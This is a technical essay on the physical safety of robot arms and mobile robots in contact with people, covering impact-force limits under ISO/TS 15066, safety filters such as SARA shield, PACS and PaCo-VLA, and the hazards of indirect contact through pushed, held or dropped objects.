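Suppose a robot arm hits a surface at $v = 1$ m/s. Its effective mass is $m = 10$ kg. This is the mass the arm presents at the point and in the direction of the impact, and it depends on the arm's posture. The surface behaves like a spring with a stiffness of $k = 100{,}000$ N/m, so each millimetre of compression adds 100 N. If the impact loses no energy, the force at time $t$ after the first touch is

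$$F(t) = v\sqrt{mk}\,\sin\left(t\sqrt{k/m}\right).$$

The force is 100 N after 1 ms and 480 N after 5 ms. It peaks at 1,000 N after 16 ms, when the surface has been pushed in by a centimetre, and the arm has bounced off after 31 ms.

A filter that runs 20 times a second checks every 50 ms. If the impact begins at a random point in that cycle, the whole contact has a 37% chance of falling between two checks, and the force has a 69% chance of peaking before the next check.

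A faster filter would detect the impact sooner, but the robot could do little about it. Braking at 2 m/s² slows the arm by only 0.03 m/s in the 16 ms before the peak, while the surface slows it at up to 100 m/s². Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe an arm that reacts to its force sensor within 100 ms, which they consider typical of recent methods. This contact would be over by then. Reacting still helps if the robot would otherwise keep pushing.

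### Contact modes and the sampling margin

Contact also changes which equations apply. A contact mode specifies whether each pair of surfaces sticks, slides or is separated. Separated surfaces exert no force on each other. Between sliding surfaces, friction opposes the motion and equals the friction coefficient times the force pressing them together. Between sticking surfaces, friction takes whatever value prevents sliding, up to that same limit. A foot that can touch the floor at four corners has up to 3⁴ = 81 contact modes, and a small slip at one corner changes the equations.

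Contact undermines the simple safety margin $\ell T M$ for a filter that checks at intervals of $T$, because it greatly raises both the speed bound $M$ and the Lipschitz constant $\ell$. For the wheeled robot, $M$ is about 2 in free motion but about 100 during the impact, when the acceleration reaches 100 m/s². The acceleration also changes by $k/m$, or 10,000 m/s², per metre of compression, which raises $\ell$. For a barrier function that contains the squared speed, like the car's, $\ell$ is about 20,000 at 1 m/s. With 20 checks a second, the margin is about 100,000, compared with 0.97 for the car. No command can meet a condition this strict, and reducing the margin to 1 would take two million checks a second.

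The problem is worse in rigid-body models, which treat surfaces as infinitely stiff. The velocity jumps instantly from 1 m/s to zero, or to a rebound velocity, so neither $M$ nor $\ell$ is finite and the margin does not exist. These models need a separate rule, called a reset map, that gives the state just after an impact from the state just before it.

### Limiting energy before contact

The usual solution is to ensure the robot is already moving slowly enough when it touches someone. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, calls this power and force limiting. The robot may touch a person while moving, as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for the part of the body it touches. The main alternative, speed and separation monitoring, stops the robot before anyone can reach it.

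Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from a collision between two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass $m_R$, the body part has effective mass $m_H$, and the spring represents the tissue. When the tissue is most compressed, both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed, and the kinetic energy that has gone missing is stored in the tissue:

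$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2 = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

The highest allowed speed is therefore $F_{\max}/\sqrt{\mu k}$. The force peaks at greatest compression, so what happens afterward does not affect this limit.

For a hand, the specification gives an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and a force limit of 280 N for short contacts. If the hand is free to recoil, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may hit it at up to 1.36 m/s. A hand trapped against a table cannot recoil and behaves like an infinitely heavy body, so the reduced mass $\mu$ rises to 10 kg and the speed limit drops to 0.32 m/s. The arm may therefore have 9.2 J of kinetic energy when it hits a free hand, but only 0.52 J when it hits a trapped one.

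The higher limit is safe only if the hand stays free to move. After a fully elastic collision at 1.36 m/s, the arm would still be moving at 1.2 m/s, with nearly 80% of its kinetic energy. If there is a table just behind the hand, the arm could then clamp the hand against it at almost four times the speed allowed for clamping.

### Where the limits come from

The force limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice those forces. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 adopts the limits unchanged.

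Pain usually begins before injury, so a limit based on pain should be conservative. But it does not measure how severe an injury could be, and it can fail for sharp objects. Thumm and colleagues cite tests in which the specification's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged object hit a clamped body part. They also criticize a simpler rule that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. By the formula above, an arm with an effective mass of more than about 17 kg exerts more than 280 N on a clamped hand even at that speed.

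The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. The true effective mass varies with posture and direction, so the estimate makes the robot needlessly slow in some postures and too fast in others.

The specification's wording is also disputed. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that ISO/TS 15066 defines "transient" and "quasi-static" contact twice. The first definitions depend only on whether the body part can recoil, while the second also depend on how long the force lasts. Many modern arms pull back as soon as they detect a collision, so a clamped hand may receive only a short blow, which fits neither category. For the UR10e, a common industrial arm, one reading allows about 1.25 m/s at the hand and another only 0.28 m/s. If the hand is clamped, the formula predicts about 1,100 N at the higher speed, four times the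 limit.

Even the lower speeds were not reliably safe. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into a measuring device as stiff as a hand, at speeds meant to keep the force within 280 N. With the arms near the centre of their working range, the peak forces were between 289 and 427 N. For one arm, they could calculate the mass from the arm's full dynamics instead of using the specification's estimate. The calculated mass was lower, which allowed a higher speed, and the peak force rose from 289 to 413 N.

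They recommend measuring forces instead of calculating them, and they estimate that measuring takes over five hours for three contact points and two body parts. That much time may be acceptable for a robot that repeats one motion. But a learned controller can reach a person in postures nobody has measured, so it needs a limit that software can calculate while the robot moves.

### SARA shield

Thumm and colleagues built such a system, a predictive filter called SARA shield. In each control cycle:

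1. It adds a full braking manoeuvre to the next short piece of the intended motion.
2. It calculates all the space that each part of the robot and each part of the person could occupy during that time.
3. If these regions do not overlap, no contact is possible and the motion passes.
4. If they overlap, it determines whether the robot could clamp the person, either against an object such as a table or between two of its own links.
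5. It compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, contact type and tool shape. If the energy is too high, the robot follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The shield treats clamping as possible unless it can prove that the gap is wider than the body part or that every point on the robot link is moving away from the surface. It checks every point because another part of the link could be closing in while the nearest point moves away. If two hands could be trapped together, the shield treats them as one thicker body part with the lower of the two energy limits.

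The limits vary greatly with tool shape and with whether the hand is free or clamped. An edged tool may deliver up to 0.375 J to a free hand but only 0.02 J to a clamped one, which limits a 10 kg arm to 0.27 and 0.06 m/s respectively. A wedge may hit a free hand with 2.0 J, four times the limit for a blunt surface, because the two limits are based on different kinds of harm. The blunt limit comes from the specification's pain thresholds, while the wedge limit comes from tests of skin damage on substitute tissue and rests on the assumption that human skin behaves like an animal's dewclaw.

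To measure lost productivity, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path under different safety methods.

| Method | Share of the unprotected robot's path completed, blunt tool |
| --- | --- |
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
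| Stop at the last moment before contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On the real arm, SARA shield reached 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping before contact. Classifying contacts clearly helped in the simulation, but the published limits don't fully explain why. The limits for blunt tools are the same for free and clamping contact, so classification should have made no difference with those tools.

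In collision tests against a force-measuring device, with four tool shapes and limits for five body parts, no clamping impact exceeded its force limit. In the free-contact tests, the arm struck a pendulum, and the energy the pendulum gained always stayed below the limit. The pendulum tests may understate the arm's energy, because a pendulum receives all of it only if the two have equal effective mass and the collision is perfectly elastic.

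The proof requires the person's position to be known within a fixed error and delay. It also assumes that people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s, that the robot follows its planned path closely, and that a map contains every fixed object that could trap someone. The shield compares energies at the start and end of each short interval, so the proof strictly holds only if the energy does not peak in between.

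Finally, the proof assumes that people do not move into a harmful contact. If a free hand moving at 1.6 m/s hit a stationary robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, the force would be about 330 N, which is over the limit, and no filter on the robot can prevent that.

### Slowing down on the policy's own path

SARA shield brakes the robot without changing its path. This suits learned controllers because a filter that pushes a robot off its path can move it into positions that its training hardly covered, as happened to Huang and colleagues' arm. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies path-consistent braking to diffusion policies, which gradually turn random noise into an action chunk, and to a VLA policy.

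The PACS filter converts a whole action chunk into one smooth path that the robot can physically follow. It then checks up to 1,000 times a second whether the robot may continue along that path or has to brake. The policy's inputs are camera images and joint angles, with no direct measurement of speed, so they are not unfamiliar when the robot is slow or stationary. In simulations where the robot had to stop before contact, planning a path through the whole chunk instead of treating each motion separately raised average success from 41% to 69%.

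The experiments used a real Franka arm on three tasks. In sorting, the arm picked up blocks while a person reached for others, and it had to be stationary during any contact. In handover, the arm took a block from a person's hand, with its kinetic energy limited to 0.265 J for free contact and 0.014 J for clamping. In feeding, it put a fork into a mouth, with a limit of 0.001 J to protect the eyes. For an effective mass of 3 kg, this corresponds to a maximum speed of 2.6 cm/s.

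Success averaged 80% across the tests with the filter and 79% without it. The robot never violated its safety condition with the filter, but without it, every run contained violations and the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time. A state counted as unsafe if a contact was possible and the robot had too much energy for it, so these runs did not necessarily end in a collision. In the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 43% of runs with a filter based on a control barrier function, compared with 80% with PACS.

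A robot that only brakes along its path cannot get around an obstacle that stays where it is. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work. The feeding results come from a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The researchers also tried the task on a real person but report no measurements from that test.

### What a passivity shield bounds

In some tasks, the contact itself is the purpose. A robot that plugs in a connector has to press, respond to resistance and adjust. In *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026), the VLA policy does not command the motors directly. It identifies the target and the stage of the task, and proposes how the arm should yield when something pushes on it. The controller makes the arm imitate a mass on a spring with a damper:

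$$M\dot{v} + Dv + Kx = F.$$

Here $F$ is the measured contact force, $x$ and $v$ are the arm's displacement and velocity relative to its target motion, and the policy proposes the virtual mass $M$, damping $D$ and stiffness $K$.

Changing these values during contact can be dangerous. If the virtual spring is compressed by 5 cm and the stiffness jumps from 500 to 2,000 N/m, the spring holds 1.9 J more, which the arm can release into whatever it is touching. A passive system cannot add energy in this way, because it never gives out more than it initially stored plus what it has since received.

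The shield checks every proposal 250 times a second. It first limits the mass, damping and stiffness to fixed ranges, and requires enough damping to offset any increase in mass. It then subtracts the energy needed for any increase in mass or stiffness from an "energy tank", a running total that energy lost to damping refills up to a maximum. If the tank holds too little energy for the whole change, the shield applies only part of it.

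The theorem states that, in each step,

$$S_k - S_{k-1} \le F_k^\top v_k\,\Delta t + \varepsilon_k.$$

$S$ is the energy in the virtual mass and spring plus the energy in the tank. The first term on the right is the work that the contact force does on the arm during the step, and $\varepsilon_k$ is a numerical error. The bound holds for any proposal, even a random one, if the displacement and speed stay within assumed limits and the controller satisfies a similar energy condition when its settings do not change. The theorem therefore mainly rules out extra energy from changing those settings.

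Passivity does not bound the peak force, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The 10 kg arm in the opening example brings 5 J into the collision and adds no more energy, so it is passive throughout, yet the force reaches 1,000 N. None of the paper's 192 simulated connector trials violated the passivity condition, but 4.7% broke the limits on force or torque.

A separate force monitor handles such cases by stopping the arm when the sideways force reaches 25 N. Because it reacts after contact, it works only when the arm approaches slowly. In the opening example, the force could reach 390 N within one 4 ms cycle. At 1 cm/s, the same contact would peak at 10 N.

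On a real arm, PaCo-VLA inserted the connector in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 for a controller with only an energy tank, and no attempt exceeded the force thresholds. With a heavier electric-car charging plug, it succeeded in 17 of 30. These are good results for a difficult task, but they don't show the arm would be safe if a hand got in the way. Zanella and colleagues call equating passivity with safety a common misconception, since a passive robot can still release a lot of stored energy very quickly.

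### Enlarging a model until it contains the recordings

Contact is especially hard to model. Reachset conformance is a way to test and repair a model. A model is conformant if its reachable set contains every measurement recorded from the real system. If some measurements fall outside the set, software adds uncertainty to the model until the set contains them.

Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, were the first to obtain reachset conformance for a robot that makes and breaks contact. Their model has two modes, "no contact" and "contact", each with linear equations. It switches modes when the robot's tip reaches or leaves the surface, and a reset map can add uncertainty at the switch. The software splits each recording by mode and finds the smallest uncertainties that cover the data. An outer calculation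 adjusts physical quantities such as mass and stiffness.

In the experiments, a three-joint arm hit a wooden board at seven speeds, five times each. Fitting a model to the ten recordings at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s gave an effective mass of about 10 kg and a contact stiffness of 36,500 N/m. The model's predicted range contained every measurement at three speeds between those two, none of which were used in the fitting.

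The model failed at 0.25 m/s because the harder impact tilted the arm's mounting. Adding one recording at that speed fixed this but widened the model's allowance for error in the contact force from about ±154 N to ±240 N. That is a lot of uncertainty when trying to prove that the force stays below 300 N, the paper's example threshold.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the energy formula. For this mass and stiffness, it predicts a peak of about 150 N at 0.25 m/s, but Tang and Althoff report that impacts above 0.2 m/s can exceed 300 N. The formula leaves out the motors, which keep pushing the arm along its commanded path. This omission probably accounts for much of the difference.

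Because a conformant model is built from a limited set of recordings, it can contain all of them and still miss what the robot does next. When the researchers added a single recording from a second, larger arm, the new model contained most of that arm's measurements, but at one speed the position was briefly outside the model's bounds, though by at most 0.2 mm.

### Which contacts the guarantees cover

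| Method | What it bounds | Contacts covered | Model of the body or surface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARA shield | The arm's kinetic energy on contact | Free and clamping contact with any part of the arm | Adult pain limits for blunt contact; skin-damage limits from substitute tissue for most sharp contact |
| PACS | The same, or zero energy where contact is forbidden | Contact with the body parts chosen for each task | Energy limits set in advance for the hand and the eye |
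| PaCo-VLA | Energy gained by changing the arm's virtual mass and stiffness | Contact that the force sensor at the wrist can measure | None |
| Reachset conformance | The range of positions and forces | The recorded kind of impact, here a round tip on a wooden board | A spring and damper; no human tissue |

SARA shield and PACS come closest to guaranteeing against injury, but they limit only the energy of the first impact. An arm that starts from a gentle touch and keeps pushing can build up a large force without ever moving fast. Thumm and colleagues rely on a separate reaction to handle this sustained force, which builds up more slowly than the force of an impact and so leaves the reaction time to work.

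The limits also depend on who is being touched, and those for healthy adults don't apply to everyone a robot might meet. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, give the example of a premature infant's head, for which designers would need separate evidence. They add that clamping and contact through sharp objects or tools need criteria beyond those for blunt impacts. Robots that feed people already raise this problem because they touch the person with a fork.

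## Indirect contact: why harm through another object is hard to bound

Indirect contact is contact that a robot causes through another object. Examples are a feeding robot touching a person with its fork, a mobile robot pushing a box into someone's shins, and an arm dropping a bottle on a foot. Most monitors track only the robot, measuring its distance from a person, its speed or its energy. The object that hits the person can be closer and faster than the robot, and it can keep moving after the robot has stopped.

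### How much control the robot keeps

Indirect contact is harder to bound when the robot has less control over the object. The table compares five cases with a simple monitor that measures the distance between the robot's body and the nearest person.

| Object | Control the robot keeps | What the distance check leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmly held | Full, because the object moves with the gripper | The object's length, weight and sharp edges |
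| Tool that can slip | Full until the slip | Where the tool goes afterwards |
| Pushed | The robot can speed it up and partly steer it, but cannot slow it down | The gap in front of the object, and its motion once it separates |
| Chain of objects | Some control over the first object only | Every object in the chain |
| Dropped, thrown or toppled | None | The object's whole motion |

Suppose an arm turns about a joint 0.8 m from its gripper, and the gripper holds a board that sticks out another 0.5 m. When the gripper moves at 1 m/s, the far end of the board moves at 1.6 m/s. A check that measures distance from the gripper still gives half a metre of clearance when the end of the board touches someone. Engineers can correct this by modelling the board as another link of the arm. The methods for direct contact then apply as long as the grip holds, with the arm's mass and shape updated to include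 the board.

A stationary robot arm with an effective mass of 2 kg might be pressing a screwdriver into a screw with 50 N of force. If the tip slips off, the screw no longer resists that force. If the controller keeps applying it, the tool accelerates at 25 m/s² and reaches 1 m/s after 2 cm. This takes 40 ms, which is less than one cycle of a filter that runs 20 times a second.

In a chain of collisions, the last object can move faster than anything the robot touched. A 40 kg cabinet moving at 1 m/s would send a stationary 1 kg box off at 1.95 m/s if the collision were perfectly elastic.

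Once a robot releases an object, the robot's distance and speed no longer affect the danger. A 1 kg bottle that falls one metre lands after 0.45 seconds at 4.4 m/s, with nearly 10 J of energy, even if the robot stands still. Robots also release objects on purpose, as when they hand something to a person. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) defines a handover as ending when the giver has fully released the object. If the person's grip is not yet firm, the object falls beside them. A strict distance check would prevent such accidents only by keeping the robot too far away to hand anything over.

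### The shape of what the robot holds

A firmly held object is the easiest case to bound, but its shape can matter as much as the arm's speed. The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 apply to blunt contact, and almost no data existed on how edged and pointed tools injure a hand. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) began collecting such data by dropping weights on dead animal tissue.

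The researchers used 117 pig dew claws, whose bones and soft tissue resemble those of a human finger, and 39 chicken drumsticks. They hit each in three places with weights that ended in a 90-degree wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet 1.5 mm thick. The mass varied between about 0.5 and 8 kg and the speed between 0.2 and 2 m/s. The tissue lay on a support, as a hand would if a tool pinned it to a table. A medical professional had classified the kinds of injury beforehand.

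| Weight's tip | Average force when it cut a pig claw's skin | Average force when it cut a drumstick's skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wedge | 1,279 N | 93 N |
| Pointed corner | 496 N | 78 N |
| Sheet | 860 N | 94 N |

On the pig claws, the pointed corner cut the skin at less than half the force the wedge needed, although the forces varied widely within each group. Above 1 m/s, the corner also injured muscle when the moving mass was only 0.6 kg, and the sheet damaged bone when the moving mass was 2.6 kg.

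Kirschner and colleagues then used a real arm, in a posture with low effective mass, to pin pig claws against a wall. A screwdriver moving at 0.1 m/s hit bone 16 times, and an electronics board moving at 0.2 m/s hit bone 13 times. Both left imprints but no open wounds. The researchers conclude that contact with edged or pointed objects seems feasible below 0.5 m/s, and up to 1 m/s if the effective mass is low enough.

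These limits are a first estimate. The researchers tested each combination of mass, speed and tip only three times, so they did no statistical analysis. They also used dead tissue, which cannot show bruises. The choice of animal matters too, since the wedge needed about 14 times as much force to cut a pig claw as a drumstick. Slaughterhouses heat-treat pig skin, which toughens it, so limits from the pig claws could be too high for a living hand. The tests also leave out slicing, where an edge moves along the skin.

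For one known screwdriver in a fixed grip, an engineer could still derive a cautious speed limit from such data. But a VLA policy in a kitchen may pick up a spatula and then a knife. Its monitor would have to recognise each object, determine which end points outwards, and detect whether the object turns in the gripper.

### A cabinet that outruns the robot

A pushed object poses a different problem, because the robot's brakes do not act on it. Suppose a wheeled robot pushes a cabinet across a room at 1 m/s and then brakes at 2 m/s², stopping in 0.25 m. The cabinet is not attached to the robot, so only friction with the floor slows it. If the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the cabinet decelerates at $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s².

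With a coefficient of 0.1, the cabinet slows at only 0.98 m/s². It separates from the robot as soon as the brakes act and slides 0.51 m. On castors, with rolling resistance equivalent to a coefficient of 0.02, it rolls 2.5 m. In general, a cabinet that starts at speed $v$ travels

$$\frac{v^2}{2\,\min(a_b,\ \mu g)},$$

where $a_b$ is the robot's braking. The robot's stopping distance is therefore a bound on the cabinet's travel only if $\mu g$ is at least 2 m/s², which requires a coefficient of about 0.20.

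If a person is standing in front of the cabinet, which is 0.4 m deep, a monitor that starts to respond when the robot is 0.47 m from the person leaves only 7 cm between the person and the cabinet. The robot needs 0.35 m to stop even if it doesn't accelerate during its reaction time, so it drives the cabinet into the person. Measuring from the front of the cabinet fixes this only if the floor has enough friction, because the cabinet can keep sliding when the robot brakes. If the response starts with the cabinet 0.47 m away, and the learned controller speeds the robot up to 1.2 m/s before the brakes act, a cabinet with a friction coefficient of 0.1 hits the person at 0.86 m/s. A cabinet on castors hits them at 1.14 m/s. In both cases the robot stops within its guaranteed stopping distance.

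More friction would seem to be the answer, but it makes the cabinet easier to tip over. To keep the cabinet moving steadily, the robot has to push with a force of $\mu m g$, where $m$ is the cabinet's mass. If it pushes at a height of 1.2 m, this force tends to turn the cabinet about its front bottom edge with a moment of $1.2\,\mu m g$. The weight acts halfway between front and back, 0.2 m behind that edge, and resists with a moment of $0.2\,m g$. The cabinet tips if

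$$\mu > \frac{0.2}{1.2} \approx 0.17.$$

| Friction coefficient | Cabinet's travel after the robot brakes, if it stays upright | Does the push tip it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 (castors) | 2.5 m | No |
| 0.10 | 0.51 m | No |
| 0.18 | 0.28 m | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.25 m, in contact with the robot | Yes |

The cabinet runs ahead of the robot when friction is below 0.20 and tips when friction is above 0.17. No friction value rules out both hazards, so a designer cannot assume a single worst case without overlooking either toppling on a rough floor or sliding on a slippery one. With the robot's brakes, weaker was always worse, so a lower bound was enough. Friction can also reach both extremes during one push, if a castor rolls freely across the room and then catches on a door sill.

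Limiting the robot's energy also does not bound the harm from a toppling object. Suppose a cabinet is 1.8 m tall, weighs 40 kg and has its centre of mass in the middle. The robot can bring it to its balance point by raising that centre only 2.2 cm, which takes 8.6 J. The fall then releases about 280 J, nearly all of it from gravity, and the top of the cabinet can reach someone 1.8 m in front of its base.

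Pushing lower, at a height of 0.5 m, would help because the cabinet would then tip only if the friction coefficient exceeded 0.40. Any coefficient between 0.20 and 0.40 would avoid both hazards. But someone would have to establish that the coefficient is in that range, and the monitor would have to check the height of the push, because the learned controller chooses it.

### From one cabinet to a general argument

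The difficulty extends well beyond cabinets. The argument that robot-centred guarantees do not cover indirect contact has five premises:

1. The object's state must be part of the model.
2. The object's mass, friction and support are unknown.
3. The robot can push the object but often cannot pull it, so it may lose control on separation.
4. The possible contact modes multiply with the number of bodies.
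5. Stopping the robot need not stop the object.

If all five premises hold, bounding only the robot's motion does not bound the harm, and a monitor lacks the figures it needs to bound the object's motion. Each premise has exceptions, some large enough to be useful.

### The object's state must be in the model

*Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for a robot that reaches into a crowded shelf. The paper's safety rule is that no object may tilt by more than a set angle (15 degrees in the simulations). The robot's next state depends on its present state and the command. An object's next state depends on these, on its own present state and, in a group, on the states of the other objects.

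The same push from a robot in the same state can be harmless or dangerous depending on whether a cabinet stands on rubber feet or castors. A monitor that reads only the robot's state must treat both cases the same, so it either permits the dangerous push or forbids the harmless one.

One objection is that robots already push objects competently without tracking them. In *Robust Single-Point Pushing with Force Feedback* (2023), a mobile robot pushes a box in a straight line through a single point of contact. The robot starts with a rough estimate of the box's position and then measures only the contact force. The method is intended for places such as long, straight hallways in warehouses and factories, where the robot may not be able to track the box reliably.

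That works while the robot and the box stay in contact. When they separate, the force drops to zero and the robot has no measurement of the box. *Force Push* (2024) describes a similar controller that turns the pushing direction until the robot detects contact again. The method assumes that the box does not move after contact breaks. This is reasonable for slow pushing, where inertia is negligible, but the cabinet on castors rolls 2.5 m after contact breaks.

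Another reply is that a learned world model could predict the object's motion from camera images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that realistic-looking predictions can hide errors in the physics, and that models which represent objects separately can miss rare or hidden ones. The cabinet's motion depends mainly on whether it has feet or castors, and a camera at the robot's height may produce the same picture in either case.

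### How much identical pushes differ

Even a model that includes the object needs values for its friction, its mass and how its weight is spread over the floor. Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016), in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, measured how predictable pushing is under nearly ideal conditions. An industrial arm accurate to 0.1 mm pushed a square steel block, 9 cm wide, a distance of 15 cm at 2 cm/s. It repeated the same push 2,000 times on each of four surfaces: the hard plastics ABS and Delrin, plywood, and rubbery polyurethane.

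The block's final position had a standard deviation of 3.4 mm on Delrin (5% of the average distance it moved) and 11.7 mm on polyurethane (12.5%). On ABS, the final positions formed at least three clusters, so a single average with a margin around it describes them poorly. A standard simulation had an error larger than this spread. It predicted the block would move 98 mm along one axis, whereas the averages on the four surfaces ranged from 51 to 94 mm.

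Yu and colleagues also measured the friction directly and found that it varied with almost everything they tested. A hundred passes over the same new surface lowered the coefficient by 2% to 22%. On polyurethane, friction was about 1.5 times as strong in some directions as in others, and the coefficient rose from about 0.3 in the slow tests to as much as 1.0 at higher speeds.

Friction changes of this size would affect how far the cabinet slides and whether it tips. If its friction coefficient fell from 0.16 to 0.12, as the block's did on Delrin, it would slide 0.42 m instead of 0.32 m. On a floor like the polyurethane, a slow test push would give a coefficient of about 0.3, which is safe for a push at a height of 0.5 m. At working speed, the coefficient could exceed 0.40, and the cabinet would then tip.

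Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, make the best case that the variation in these results is not random. After each push, the arm dragged the block back to the middle of the surface, leaving it at a slightly different angle. Because friction depends on direction, each angle gave a different path. Ma and Rodriguez fitted a curve that predicts the outcome from the starting angle, which removed most of the spread on two of the surfaces.

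| Surface | Friction coefficient when new and after 100 passes | Spread of final positions along one axis | Prediction error once the starting angle is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABS | 0.15, 0.13 | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Delrin | 0.16, 0.12 | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Plywood | 0.28, 0.24 | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm |
| Polyurethane | 0.29, 0.28 | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm |

They describe the variability as "explainable but inevitable in practice". Friction follows laws that researchers can uncover in a laboratory with 2,000 pushes of one block on one board, but a robot in a building would need the same knowledge for each pair of object and floor, including the effects of direction, speed and wear.

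The robot could instead learn about the object while it works. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) estimates friction and mass distribution from a few slow pushes, then plans safe motions that allow for the remaining uncertainty. This is probably the most practical answer, although the test pushes are themselves indirect contact, and the estimate no longer holds when a drawer slides open or the floor changes to carpet. More data of the same kind may not improve the model much. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (2017) fitted a pushing model to about 600 measurements for each pair of object and surface, and found that further training data barely improved it.

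*Quasi-static Analysis of Planar Sliding Using Friction Patches* (2019) reaches the usual engineering conclusion that nominal friction values may be inadequate and a robot must correct its pushes with feedback. Feedback works well for errors of a centimetre at 2 cm/s, but it requires that the robot can still influence the object when it detects the error.

### Pushing without pulling

A flat bumper or a closed fist can press on a cabinet but cannot pull it back. The contact force is never negative, so the cabinet can never slow down faster than $\mu g$, whatever the robot does. Let $d$ be the distance from the cabinet to a person. The barrier function for this hazard is

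$$h = 2\mu g\,d - v^2,$$

which is non-negative when the cabinet would stop in time. After separation, $d$ shrinks at rate $v$ and $v$ falls at rate $\mu g$, so the rate of change of $h$ is $-2\mu g v + 2v\mu g = 0$. The robot's command does not appear in this expression. If $h$ is negative when the two separate, it stays negative until the cabinet hits the person, and no command from the monitor can change that.

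The monitor therefore has to act earlier, by limiting how fast the robot may push. With a person half a metre ahead and no allowance for reaction time, the limit is 0.99 m/s for an object with a friction coefficient of 0.1 and 0.44 m/s for one on castors.

Research on pushing mostly covers cases where the pusher and the object stay in contact. *Pushing Everything Everywhere All At Once* (2025) follows earlier work in calling a push stable if contact lasts throughout, and it calculates which motions of the object such a push can produce. The result does not cover the object's motion after contact ends.

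Robots can often recover from a partial loss of contact. In a trial in *Pushing in the Dark* (2024), a mobile robot with a touch sensor on its front pushed a box towards a target behind its starting position. As the robot turned, it lost most of its contact with the box and touched it at only one point, near the robot's edge. The robot moved sideways, kept control of the box and delivered it. It had approached the box at 1 cm/s, and the box did not roll away while the robot adjusted.

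The strongest objection to this premise is that the robot can push slowly. The distance a cabinet coasts depends on the square of its speed, so at 0.1 m/s even a cabinet on castors rolls only 2.5 cm. If the floor is level and friction has a known lower limit, engineers could certify such a push with a small margin. But on a slope steeper than about 1 in 50, gravity overcomes the castors' rolling resistance, and the cabinet speeds up after separation no matter how slowly the robot was pushing.

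A robot that grips the cabinet can pull it as well as push it. When the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the gripper has to pull with about 72 N to slow a 40 kg cabinet on castors at the same rate. The cabinet counts as firmly held as long as the grip and the handle withstand that force.

### How the contact modes multiply

Each additional object adds more contacts. In a two-dimensional model, each contact can stick, slide one way, slide the other way or separate (*Lyapunov stability analysis of rigid body systems with multiple contacts*, 2022). With $c$ contacts, there are $4^c$ contact modes. When a robot pushes one box at a single point and the box rests on two corners, there are three contacts and 64 modes. With three such boxes in a row, and neighbouring boxes touching at two points, there are 11 contacts and about 4.2 million modes.

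This count is too high for a single rigid object, because its corners cannot move independently. *Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* (2021) explains that for one flat body among fixed ones, the number of slip combinations grows only with the square of the number of contacts. *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) reports that in three dimensions, the number for one object grows as $N^d$, where $N$ is the number of contacts and $d$ is the number of independent ways the object can move. One object usually has 50 to 400 modes, few enough for a planner to list them all.

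The saving depends on the exponent staying small. A free object in three dimensions can move in six independent ways and three objects can move in 18, so if the same formula applies to groups, the count grows exponentially with the number of objects. Jin and colleagues also describe the interactions between objects as growing exponentially, and add that physics models of dense clutter are often too slow to use.

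A monitor could avoid listing contact modes by tracking energy. The 40 kg cabinet at 1 m/s has 20 J of kinetic energy, and on a level floor nothing it hits can end up with more than that, whichever surfaces stick or slide. This bound is valid unless something topples or a spring releases, but it is very loose. If a 1 kg box received all 20 J, it would leave at 6.3 m/s and, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, slide 20 m. A direct hit from the cabinet can send the box at most 1.9 m, but a monitor that relied on the energy bound would have to keep people 20 m away.

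### One impact, several outcomes

Even a complete list of modes would not always determine what happens next. Halm and Posa (2019), in *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts*, study impacts so close together that nobody can tell their order. In rigid-body models, the outcome can depend on that order.

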